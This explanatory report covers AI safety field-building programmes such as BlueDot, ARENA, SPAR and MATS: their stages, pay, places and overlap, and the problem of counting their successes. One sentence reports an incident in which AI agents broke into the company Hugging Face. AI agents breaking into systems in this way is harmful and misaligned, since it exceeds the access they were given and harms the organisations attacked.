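# Division of labour among AI safety field-building organisations, and when coordination helps

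## What AI safety field-building organisations do

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a language model will deceive its users, and non-technical work, such as drafting regulation. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety, training them, connecting them or placing them in jobs, rather than doing the research or policy work itself. Some funders call it capacity building.

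*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists fellowships, career advice, conferences, student groups, shared offices, public communication and grantmaking as field-building activities. Much of this work is done through programmes, which here means courses, bootcamps, workshops, fellowships and mentoring schemes. The usual argument for funding them is that they have a multiplier effect, since someone who helps ten people into useful jobs may bring about more work than she could have done alone. Whether she does depends on what those ten would have done without her. Nobody observes that directly, so the value of any one programme is hard to establish.

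### From first interest to a job

People in the field use the term "pipeline" for the stages from first interest to a job. Lena, an invented participant, is a computer science student who codes well but has never done research.

Lena belongs to a student group at her university that meets every week to discuss readings on AI risk. The group mostly gives her motivation and company. She gets arguments she can dispute, friends who take the problem seriously, and someone to tell her where to apply next. Such groups depend on a few organisers, and according to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, many struggle to start, stay active or recruit new leaders. Kairos, a field-building organisation, supports them through its Pathfinder programme.

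Next, Lena can take an online course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, spread over six weeks or packed into six days. For each unit, she reads and writes for two or three hours, then joins about eight other participants and a facilitator for a two-hour video discussion. She finishes with a rough understanding of the open problems and the methods people are trying on them. Nearly all the later programmes are more selective, and a BlueDot certificate raises an applicant's chances with them, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.

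So far Lena has only read and talked, and a bootcamp would teach her to build things. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs for four to five weeks in London. It selects people through a coding test and an interview, and expects to take about 30 in its October and November 2026 round. Participants work in pairs through set exercises in which they build a small language model and look for the mechanisms inside it, train systems by reinforcement learning, and write tests of what models can do. They finish with a week-long project. Many mentors on later programmes assume that applicants know this material. Lena could also study it at home, since ARENA puts it online and runs a chat group for people who study alone.

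Then Lena needs a piece of research with her name on it. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches her with an experienced researcher for a three-month remote project. The work usually takes 5 to 20 hours a week, so she can keep up her degree or a job, and many successful participants started with no research experience. In the autumn 2025 round, about a fifth of those who applied to three to five projects got in. A project gives Lena practice at choosing a question and interpreting results, a mentor who can vouch for her and, with luck, a publication. The *Roadmap* predicts that most people will need several of these projects in a row before one produces a strong result.

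The last stage before a job is a fellowship, in which participants spend weeks or months on a project, usually under a mentor. Fellowships are often full-time and paid, though SPAR is part-time. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pays its fellows $5,000 a month, gives each a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and covers housing, meals and travel. It accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. Lena now does research all day alongside professional researchers, and because the work is so similar to the job she wants, the entry bar is high. The *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median successful applicant to a full-time fellowship has one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. Employers are selective too. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small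 fraction have what the employer is looking for.

Few people follow this sequence exactly. A machine-learning researcher with several publications can apply straight to the most selective fellowships or for a job. Others apply for a job first and take a course later. One commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, who worked for a grantmaker outside the field, became serious about AI safety only after seeing a job advertised by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. The rejection letter gave detailed feedback but no links to career resources. An old classmate who worked at Coefficient Giving had sent some, and these eventually led the commenter to a BlueDot course. This is only one case, but it illustrates the gaps between stages, when one organisation has finished with a person and no other has heard of them yet. The post also describes "fellowship hopping",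 in which people move from one fellowship to another without taking a job. They may do this by choice or because there are too few jobs.

Lena's route also has the most places. Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 other fellows. Generalists, who mainly run programmes, operations and organisations rather than do research, have far fewer stages to move through. 80,000 Hours reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, while only a few qualified people contacted it about a job helping to run the fellowship.

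### Who pays

Lena has paid nothing for any of this, which is normal. ARENA housed and fed her and bought her ticket to London, and MATS paid her to attend. Most of these organisations are charities or rely on philanthropic money; BlueDot Impact calls itself a philanthropic startup and has raised $71 million. Every AI safety programme listed in *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* was free to participants, its author told a reader. The reader had asked about Algoverse, a research-training company that charges tuition for its main AI research programme, around $3,000 by the reader's account. Algoverse's founder replied that its AI safety fellowship is separate, free and funded by philanthropic organisations.

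Free places are good for applicants, but they remove the information that prices would provide. If two fee-charging language schools on the same street taught the same evening class, and there were only enough students for one, one school would eventually have to cut its fees or close. Two free programmes don't face this pressure, because each can fill every place for as long as donors renew its grants. Even if a programme is full, its participants might have learnt the same things at the other one. And when a stage of the pipeline is missing, there is no high price to attract someone to provide it.

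Application numbers are a poor measure of how many people would have gone without training if one of the programmes had not existed. ARENA expects its form to take no more than 90 minutes, so a sensible applicant applies to several programmes and is counted by each. Thousands of applications do show that many people would like a free or paid place.

### How large the field is, and how it got here

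According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The later figure comes from an estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. Its compiler listed more than a hundred organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each from team pages, professional profiles and published work. The estimate covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out academics who do the same work without the label. The field has almost certainly grown, but the exact rate is uncertain, partly because some of the rise since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations rather than from hiring.

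Another pair of figures shows how imprecise such counts are. 80,000 Hours says that more than 7,000 people have taken part in BlueDot's courses and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only the 1,100 people counted in 2025, almost all of them would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the two figures use different definitions of an AI safety job, or the field has grown a lot since that count. BlueDot Impact claims to have trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, but says only that "100s" now work in the area.

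Whatever the right total, the number of people going through fellowships is large for a field of this size. About 2,300 fellows are expected in 2026, roughly twice the workforce counted in 2025. Some may be counted twice because they attend two programmes. Even so, unless employers grow very fast, many fellows will have to do another fellowship or look for work outside the field.

The organisations that train them are young. Their programmes developed separately, each around the people who started it, and nobody assigned the stages in advance. Some began as student side projects, including MATS, which Stanford students ran part-time. Ryan Kidd, a physics doctoral student, took part in the MATS pilot, sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and soon joined the team. He has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022. MATS has supported several hundred participants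 since 2021. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a paper on recruiting from consulting firms, describes that number as meaningful but small for the task. In 2026 MATS moved to three rounds a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for founders and field-builders. ARENA has reached its ninth round. Kairos, then a new organisation, took over SPAR, which grew from 80 projects and 309 participants in autumn 2025 to more than 130 projects the following spring.

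### Overlap, duplication and coordination

Suppose two charities each run a free soup kitchen on the same street on Tuesdays. They overlap, because they offer a similar service to the same people. If the Tuesday queue is long enough to fill both kitchens, the overlap may do no harm, and closing one would leave people hungry. But if both kitchens throw food away every Tuesday while nobody on the street serves a meal on Thursday, the overlap does more harm than good, and that makes it duplication.

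Coordination is any arrangement by which organisations take each other's plans or information into account. The two managers would be coordinating if they talked and one of them moved to Thursday, if they merged, or if they just kept a shared calendar. Coordination takes organisations' time and reduces their independence, so it can do more harm than the waste it was meant to prevent.

ARBOx, a free bootcamp in Oxford, teaches a compressed version of the syllabus from ARENA, which runs in London, about an hour away by train. Alumni of both programmes have gone on to become MATS and LASR Labs fellows. The programmes clearly overlap, but it is harder to say whether they duplicate each other. A second bootcamp needs its own rooms, teachers and admissions round, but ARBOx avoids most of the work of writing a course and can take people for whom ARENA, with its 30 or so places, has no room. Settling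 the question would require knowing how many good applicants the two programmes turn away between them and what happens to those people afterwards.

Organisations can overlap in a less visible way by drawing on the same mentors. SPAR has asked most of its mentors for 2 to 12 hours a week, and its spring 2026 mentors included people from MATS, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Time these researchers give to a SPAR project is unavailable to other programmes, so two fellowships might compete for mentors' time even if they serve quite different participants.

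### Who has to decide

Programme leaders are usually the first to notice when their programmes overlap with others. For example, a leader may learn that another bootcamp has announced dates in the same month as hers. She can move her dates, teach something different, pass on the names of good applicants she has to reject, or carry on as before. She has to choose knowing very little about other programmes' applicants, though she knows her own well.

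A funder may receive grant applications from both bootcamps. He can compare their budgets and lists of successful alumni and, unlike the programme lead, he can reject one of the applications. But some people may be on both lists, and neither applicant can tell him what those people would have done if only one bootcamp had been available.

The would-be coordinator has no programme and no money to give away. She thinks the two bootcamps should share an application form, or that somebody should at least track who is running what and when, but she has to persuade busy people who are free to say no. Before she asks a donor for a salary, she needs some reason to believe that the hours and places she saves will be worth more than she costs.

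## Finding out which organisation does what

Programme leaders, funders and would-be coordinators all need to know who else works in their part of the pipeline. They can find out by making a spreadsheet with one row for each programme.

### Where to find the names

AISafety.com is probably the broadest public directory. It lists organisations, courses, events and funders, and a small team maintains it with help from volunteers. The 80,000 Hours job board shows who is hiring and for what, but it has no single filter for field-building roles. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* also lists programmes, but only for the readers in its title. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs across the field, is a good place to start for evidence about which skills employers lack. Zurek also published a list of the posts and documents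 she collected for it.

Directories are good for names and links. To compare programmes, a mapmaker has to open each programme's own page and copy out the details.

### What to record

Each programme needs its own row, because one organisation may do several jobs. BlueDot Impact is best known for online courses, but its *Programs* page also advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco and a week for people who might start an organisation together. BlueDot also gives grants of up to $200,000 to people changing careers or starting projects. If the map had one row for BlueDot, marked "courses", someone planning a fellowship would miss a competitor and someone planning a project would miss a possible funder.

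The first things to write down are what each programme does and what stage its participants have reached. Programme names are little help, because "fellowship" can mean very different things. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gives student organisers money for their groups and pairs them with more experienced organisers. BlueDot's Deep Field Fellowship teaches newcomers about the whole field, while MATS fellows do full-time research. Entry requirements are a better guide. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in several countries, looks for people who have taken a first step, such as finishing a BlueDot course. ARENA also expects participants to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

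The next thing to find out is whether a programme's subject is technical, governance or generalist. For governance programmes, the country matters too. Someone who wants to work on American policy will probably have to live in Washington, and some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. A fellowship in Brussels and one in Washington may therefore teach similar skills but have few applicants in common.

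A programme's place and length are easy to find, but its dates matter too. For summer 2026, Pivotal scheduled a nine-week research fellowship at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace in Shoreditch, starting on 29 June. LASR Labs scheduled a 13-week fellowship in the same building from 20 July, so the two would overlap for almost six weeks. An ARENA bootcamp at LISA ended three days before Pivotal's start date. Even then, four of its 26 participants told ARENA that crowding had affected their concentration.

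Pay affects who can accept a place. ARENA pays no stipend, LASR Labs pays £11,000 for its 13 weeks, and MATS will pay $6,400 a month from January 2027. A parent with a mortgage might be able to live on the MATS stipend but have to turn down ARENA, even if the bootcamp would teach her more.

The safest way to record a programme's places per year is to count the people who started. ARENA selected 35 people for its summer 2026 round, but eight could not come, so 27 started. With 29 participants in January and about 30 expected in October, ARENA has roughly 85 places in 2026. Weekly hours should be listed beside this figure, because the time commitment varies widely between programmes. A part-time SPAR project takes between 65 and 260 hours in total, while MATS's Summer 2026 round asked for 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours.

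People are most likely to leave out the last column, which shows where the mentors come from. MATS had 100 mentors for its 120 fellows that summer. Many worked at AI companies or research organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also runs its own four-month fellowship, in which its researchers are the mentors, and OpenAI (2026) has announced a similar one. A new fellowship that wanted mentors from either company would compete with at least two programmes.

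### The map in autumn 2026

The table uses the organisations' own 2026 announcements where possible. The rows for IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) and Tarbell, which trains journalists, are based on 80,000 Hours. The row for Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, is based on Zurek, who took part in the fellowship's field-building track. A dash marks a detail that readers would need to ask the organisation for.

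| Programme | What it offers, and to whom | Subject | Place and length | Pay and costs covered | Places | Mentors or teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | Introductions for newcomers | AI strategy, technical, governance, biosecurity | Online; 25–40 hours | Free | Over 10,000 people since 2022 | Facilitators |
| BlueDot Deep Field Fellowship | Broad training for people who have decided to work in the field | Whole field | San Francisco; 8 weeks | Flights, housing, food | — | — |
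| Kairos's Pathfinder | Support for student organisers | General | University groups; by semester | Funding for groups | Over 100 organisers a semester | Other organisers |
| ML4Good | Bootcamps for people who have taken a first step | Technical or governance | UK and France; 9 days | Most participants pay for travel | About 20 a camp | — |
| ARENA | Bootcamp for people who can code | Technical | LISA, London; 4–5 weeks | Housing, food, travel; no stipend | About 85 in 2026 | Its own teaching staff and guests |
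| SPAR | First research projects for students and professionals | Technical, governance, security, biosecurity | Remote; 3 months part-time | Free | Over 500 expected in latest round | Researchers at companies, institutes and universities |
| MATS | Full-time research | Seven tracks, mostly research | Berkeley and London; 10–12 weeks | $6,400 a month from January 2027; housing, meals, travel | 120 in summer 2026; three rounds a year | Researchers at AI companies and institutes |
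| Astra | Full-time fellowship | Research; field-building | San Francisco Bay Area; 6 months on the field-building track | — | — | Individual mentors |
| LASR Labs | Full-time research | Technical | LISA, London; 13 weeks | £11,000; food, travel | — | Supervisors |
| Pivotal | Full-time research | Technical and policy | LISA, London; 9 weeks | Up to 6 months' further funding for strong projects | About 25 a round | External researchers |
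| Anthropic Fellows | Full-time research | Technical | 4 months | Stipend; about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic staff |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Research for outside researchers and practitioners | Mostly technical | Berkeley or remote; nearly 5 months | Stipend; computing | — | OpenAI staff |
| IAPS | Fellowship for people seeking policy jobs | Governance | 3 months | — | — | — |
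| Tarbell | Fellowship for writers | AI journalism | Professional newsrooms | Stipend | — | — |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice and a job board | Whole field | Online | Free | — | Its own advisers |
| LISA | Workspace for organisations, programmes and independent researchers | Mostly technical | London | — | — | — |

A fuller map would add GovAI's governance fellowship and ERA's research fellowship in Cambridge. It would also include Talos, which prepares people for European AI policy, and AI Safety Camp, where teams work on research projects online.

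### Where programmes crowd together

MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, Pivotal, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer a few months of supervised research, usually technical, to people near the start of a research career in AI safety. MATS also covers policy, biosecurity and other subjects. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, though, about three-quarters of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. They received 107 of the 126 offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 107 may have got in through another one.

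Zurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Zurek compiled what others had published, so this figure may partly rest on Kairos and Constellation's similar estimate and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it. The amount of training the total represents is also unclear. If it includes SPAR, whose latest round would make up at least a fifth of it, many of these fellows will have worked only a day or two a week.

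Zurek also reports that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She bases this on her own research, which she had not yet published, and most of the rates that programmes give are higher. Pivotal accepts about 3% and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026, and ARENA to between 5% and 6%. SPAR's latest round was on course to accept more than 8%. SPAR applicants can also improve their chances by applying to more projects. In autumn 2025, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got in, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Rates below 3% are not typical of the large programmes that publish their figures, though they may well be common among full-time fellowships that don't.

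Zurek found that many of these programmes admit fewer people than they could hold, even though they are so selective. Again the evidence is unpublished, and it doesn't establish why. She suspects that too few applicants to governance fellowships meet the basic requirements. Programmes may also miss good applicants. Some receive thousands of applications a round, so reviewers have little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Late withdrawals can leave places empty too, as they did at ARENA.

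MATS, by contrast, had too few places for the applicants its mentors wanted. Mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they would like to work with, and 63 of them ended up on the waiting list. If other fellowships had empty places that summer, some of those 63 people might have filled them. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, so anyone mapping the field should ask each programme how many people it could have taken, how many it took, and why the numbers differ.

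Demand for places is rising fast at the earlier stages. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. Applications to ARENA rose from about 370 to 571 between its winter and summer rounds in 2026. Some of SPAR's new applicants said they were prompted to apply by recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or an incident in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

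The number of strong applicants has grown more slowly than the total. Kairos reports that many more of the applications are now weak, though the number of good ones has increased too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 600 of the original 2,400 applicants were good enough for a place, and that 900 of the 6,000 were. Applications would have risen by 150% and good applicants by 50%, and SPAR's staff would have had to read 3,600 more applications to find 300 more good applicants. A leader who saw only the rise in applications might open a second programme when most of the applicants were unsuited to either.

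### Where there are few programmes

Junior researchers need supervision, and according to Zurek the field has too few people who can provide it. She draws on interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS. He concluded that because experienced researchers are scarce, organisations hire only people who can work well with little supervision. That makes it harder for new fellows to find jobs, even at organisations with plenty of work to do. BlueDot's research led to a similar conclusion. Both organisations know employers well, but they are not disinterested judges of what training the field needs, because they provide training themselves.

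The table partly supports them. None of its research programmes is specifically for experienced researchers, though several would accept them. Of the 26 people who completed ARENA's summer round, 12 had doctorates or were working towards them, in subjects as varied as epidemiology and particle physics. People like these may have run experiments for years and still be unable to supervise AI safety research, because they are new to it. Successif, High Impact Professionals and a few other organisations offer advice and events for mid-career professionals. Zurek argues that there is no way for large numbers of them to gain experience and credibility in the field before they look for a job.

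Research managers are also scarce. At MATS, a research manager meets most fellows and mentors every week, helps fellows plan research and get past obstacles, and coordinates projects. Someone can do this well without being an outstanding researcher, so a few people might do more good by managing others' projects than by running their own. Pivotal was advertising for research managers in spring 2026, and Kairos plans to hire some for SPAR to help its less experienced mentors. These vacancies show only that there is demand, but they mean programmes are competing for staff as well as for fellows and mentors.

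For AI security, Zurek cites a 2023 survey in which people in the field often said they needed information security experts. She also cites a more recent analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, where nearly half of the advertised positions at AI companies required security skills. She found very few programmes that teach these skills. However, MATS has a systems security track, BlueDot lists an AI security bootcamp, and about 21 of the more than 130 projects SPAR offered in spring 2026 were on security.

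Whether these fill the gap depends on what "security" means. Some SPAR projects concern protecting a company's models from theft, and others concern the use of AI for hacking. An employer that needs its servers defended would have little use for a fellow who had spent three months testing whether a chatbot can write malware. Zurek points out that demand may also change quickly, because models such as Claude Mythos can now do some of the security work. Anyone planning a two-year programme should ask employers what they expect to need when its first participants finish.

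The evidence is broader for operations staff and other generalists, but much of it is informal. Zurek draws on at least three forum posts from April 2026 about the difficulty of hiring them, and on her interviews with five senior operations professionals. Organisations can usually recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but programme managers need to know the field already. Heads of operations are the hardest to find, since they need both this knowledge and years of experience, and applicants tend to have only one or the other. IAPS had the same trouble hiring someone to help run its fellowship. New generalist programmes have started since the spring, so a map from April would already be missing some.

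One commenter on the review doubted that there was a shortage of people. Zurek had written that outside AI safety there were almost no pools of candidates with field-building experience. The commenter pointed to the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, which have employed organisers for decades, and suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places. In reply to a similar objection, Zurek said that such people exist but are hard to reach, because they share no network and rarely have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. If the commenter is right, a recruiter who spends a month contacting people at environmental charities could do more than a new fellowship. But if candidates lack knowledge of AI safety, they will need training wherever they come from.

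Zurek is least sure about governance. She counted roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guesses that a few hundred people finish them each year. The most thorough public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished evidence suggests that they need people who understand both technology and policy, and people with political experience. With so little evidence, a funder can't tell whether another governance fellowship is needed.

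Programmes are also unevenly spread by location, which a directory sorted by subject would not show. Almost every in-person programme in the table is in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A reader of Zurek's review complained that the few opportunities open to applicants from the rest of the world were for technical people. SPAR, BlueDot's courses and AI Safety Camp are online, so someone in Nairobi can do the early stages from home, but she would probably have to move for a full-time fellowship.

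### How a map can mislead

Overviews of the field go out of date within months. A summary on BlueDot Impact's website describes it as based in London, with over 5,000 people trained and $35 million raised. Its *About us* page gives San Francisco as the headquarters, with more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. 80,000 Hours lists seven staff, but BlueDot now has 20 and plans to have 50 within a year. A funder who relied on the older figures would badly underestimate how much BlueDot could do.

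Organisations also change their plans. The organisers of ARBOx, the Oxford bootcamp, announced that they were considering a stream for generalists in summer 2026, then dropped the idea. Anyone who copied the first announcement and didn't check again would have a generalist bootcamp on their map that did not take place. It helps to date every entry and check the oldest ones before making a decision.

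Even current pages can give inconsistent figures. MATS's website lists $24,000 for computing in its winter 2027 round. Its announcement of the same round lists up to $8,000 a month for non-technical projects, which is also $24,000 over three months, but up to $16,000 a month for technical ones. ARENA's report on its summer round gives 30 as the number of offers in one place and 35 as the number of people selected in another. These differences are small, but they are a reason to ask the organisation before basing an argument on a single number.

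A second difficulty is that organisations write their own descriptions, often to attract applicants or donors. Kairos calls SPAR the largest research training programme in the field, which is probably true by number of participants but may not be by hours of work. A round of 500 SPAR participants adds up to between 32,500 and 130,000 hours, depending on how much time each person gives. A MATS round of 120 people adds up to 57,600 hours, and MATS runs three rounds a year. Ranking the programmes by headcount per round would make SPAR look more than four times as big as MATS, though total hours don't measure how much people learn either.

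Zurek acknowledges a related weakness in her review. Much of it relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, above all MATS, and the part about grantmakers relies on people at Coefficient Giving. Organisations that publish little may have quite different needs. She had also been in the field for only four months when she wrote it, though several more experienced people gave her comments. The review is a good guide to which gaps to look into, but a funder should speak to employers before paying to fill one.

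Some organisations also do work that no programme advertises. ARENA's summer participants often said they learnt most about the field over lunch and dinner at LISA, where they met people from other organisations. Two of them were in hiring processes that resulted directly from being there. The table lists LISA only as a workspace, but it was also serving partly as a careers service. Fellowships sometimes recommend a rejected applicant to another programme, and Zurek thinks personal connections are the most promising route to a first job for generalists. A newcomer with no friends in the field would gain little from either. Kairos says that many field-building organisations lack good ways to tell each other about promising people, and is building a shared database to help.

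Informal ties between organisations are just as easy to miss. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, and applicants send their questions to a Constellation address. On a map, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra look like separate programmes with separate hosts. Someone who wanted to move one programme's dates to avoid the other's might be able to arrange it in a single conversation, but would learn this only by asking who handles each programme's admissions, rooms and mentors.

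## Measuring overlap and dividing credit between programmes

Two programmes can look alike on a map of the field and still attract different people. To see how much fellowships overlap in the people they attract, Christopher Clay chose nine that he thought could lead directly to a job, went through the public profiles of 647 current and former fellows, and noted which other AI safety fellowships they had done.

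Clay found that most people had done only one fellowship, but 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty (12.4%) had done another before the fellowship he was studying and 72 (11.1%) had done another afterwards, so 13 must have done others both before and after.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another before | Another after | Another at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |
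| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) | 11 (21.2%) |
| PIBBSS, aimed at people with doctorates | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 | 1 (4.8%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
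| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |

The rows add up to slightly more than 647, presumably because a few people appear under two fellowships.

Few ERA fellows had done another fellowship first, but 20.2% (17 people) did one afterwards. MATS fellows, by contrast, were more likely to have come from another fellowship than to go on to one. Clay concluded that ERA partly feeds the other programmes, which surprised him because he considers it about as competitive as most of them. A commenter who had applied to several was less surprised, having found MATS and GovAI more senior than ERA, Pivotal and Talos. The difference between ERA and MATS is too large to be due to chance, despite the small numbers. The figures for the smallest programmes are much less reliable, since one more person would have raised IAPS's figure from 33% to 42%.

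Clay also counted how many people had moved directly between each pair of programmes, in either direction. MATS shared 13 such people with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. GovAI shared 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. The counts are the same, but the governance programmes are smaller, so these people make up a larger share of their profiles. Thirteen people are about 15% of the ERA profiles but 6% of the MATS profiles. Overlap should therefore be reported as a share of both programmes.

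Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but the table lists only four IAPS fellows as having done another fellowship. Perhaps he counted most people who did both as GovAI fellows. If so, the true share of IAPS fellows who did another fellowship is higher than 33%.

### Inefficiency or a second internship

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine is meant to be much more advanced than the rest. One commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, didn't think this was particularly bad and compared it to undergraduates doing several internships at different companies. Another suggested thinking of a fellowship as money and mentoring for a career change, which some people need for three months and others for six.

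The same numbers fit both views. A second internship is useful if the student learns a different kind of work or meets a new employer, and much less useful if she takes it only because nobody has offered her a job. Another commenter wondered how many fellows come back mainly for the stipend, and whether a grant would suit them better. Clay's profiles don't show this, because people list what they did and not why. Programmes could find out by asking each successful applicant what she would do if they had turned her down.

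Some of the movement between programmes is deliberate. MATS advises would-be participants to join research programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS, or bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good. The 20 people MATS shares with SPAR and ARENA may mostly have been following this advice, so they are weak evidence of waste. The 13 people ERA shares with GovAI are closer to Clay's concern.

### What public profiles miss

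Clay estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni, because he could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, puts the number of MATS alumni at about 446, roughly twice as many as Clay found. The missing alumni may well differ from those he found. A commenter suggested that people who have left AI safety drop MATS from their profiles because their new colleagues have never heard of it, and that some senior researchers remove it to avoid messages from strangers.

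The repeat rates are probably too low. Clay points out that people are less likely to list a minor programme once they have done a famous one, so someone who later did MATS may leave a SPAR project off their profile. He also included current fellows, who have had no time to do another fellowship.

A more basic difficulty is that two programmes can compete for every applicant without sharing any alumni. If MATS and Astra both accept someone for the same summer, she can attend only one, and only that one will appear on her LinkedIn profile. Rejections won't appear there either. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application and getting into SPAR in the same season. LinkedIn would show only SPAR, although both programmes had assessed the same person.

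Programmes would have to compare applicant lists to see this kind of overlap. Suppose one fellowship has 400 applicants, another has 2,000, and 300 people applied to both. Then 75% of the smaller fellowship's applicants also applied to the larger one, but only 15% of the larger one's applicants applied to the smaller. The smaller fellowship's leader should probably ask about the larger one's dates before setting her own, while the larger one's leader might hardly notice a clash.

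Past participation is easier to study because some programmes already ask about it. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the application form for summer 2026 had fields for earlier courses and programmes. MATS should therefore have this information for about 2,200 applicants, including those it rejected, without needing to rely on their LinkedIn profiles.

### How programmes count their successes

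Coefficient Giving has published the career story of a person who found 80,000 Hours before university and then joined Oxford's effective altruism student group. Someone in the group told her to apply to ERA, where she spent a summer. She then did GovAI's fellowship, which she found even more helpful, and applied for a job at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, the student group, ERA and GovAI could each truthfully list her among the people they had helped, so a donor who added up their totals would count her four times.

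Coefficient Giving ran surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. Each covered a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. In 2023, 329 respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. A quarter mentioned a university group, 20% mentioned 80,000 Hours and 12% mentioned effective altruism conferences. Only about 2% mentioned MATS, which was then very new.

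Of the respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. This is good evidence that such programmes mattered to many people who now do the work, but it doesn't mean the programmes deserve 60% of the credit. If every respondent had given four answers, and each of the 60% had named only one funded programme, those programmes would account for only 15% of the answers. The survey also left out people who had joined the same groups and then lost interest, so it can't show how often a group succeeds.

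Programmes base their own figures on everyone who took part. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats MATS's claim that 80% of the people who attended before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Such figures depend on who replies. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or the related problem of controlling AI systems. That 78% includes the 29% of respondents who were doing alignment research independently, some of whom might have had a good grant while others faced a long wait for a job.

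The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, more than half of whom didn't reply. The true share working in the field was between about 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, and about 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to fill in a survey.

A 2025 survey had the same weakness. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS data, the 123 respondents were mostly engaged or successful alumni, so the results are an upper bound on MATS's impact. The analysis is also inconsistent about the share working at AI safety organisations. Its text gives a range of 50% to somewhat over 80%, but its table gives 83% to 100% depending on the cohort, so a funder shouldn't use either range.

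Clay also estimated about 80% for the nine fellowships he studied. He worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. MATS fellows make up a third of his profiles, which makes the agreement with MATS's figure less impressive. He also estimated that about 30 of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, in careers that some donors would count as harmful.

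Kairos counted people instead of calculating a rate. It had an AI agent search for past participants who now had full-time jobs in AI safety. Staff then checked each result and kept only people at organisations they considered committed to the mission, which left about 80. Kairos calls this a conservative count, and it probably is, since an automated search will miss some people. But hundreds of people go through SPAR in a single round, so 80 could be a small proportion of all participants.

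Kairos also argues that its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. Its reasons are that it reaches people early, that many of the 80 had been in no other organisation's programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after. The surveys may be strong evidence, but Kairos hasn't published them with the count. MATS, BlueDot and other organisations could help check whether someone had been in no other programme.

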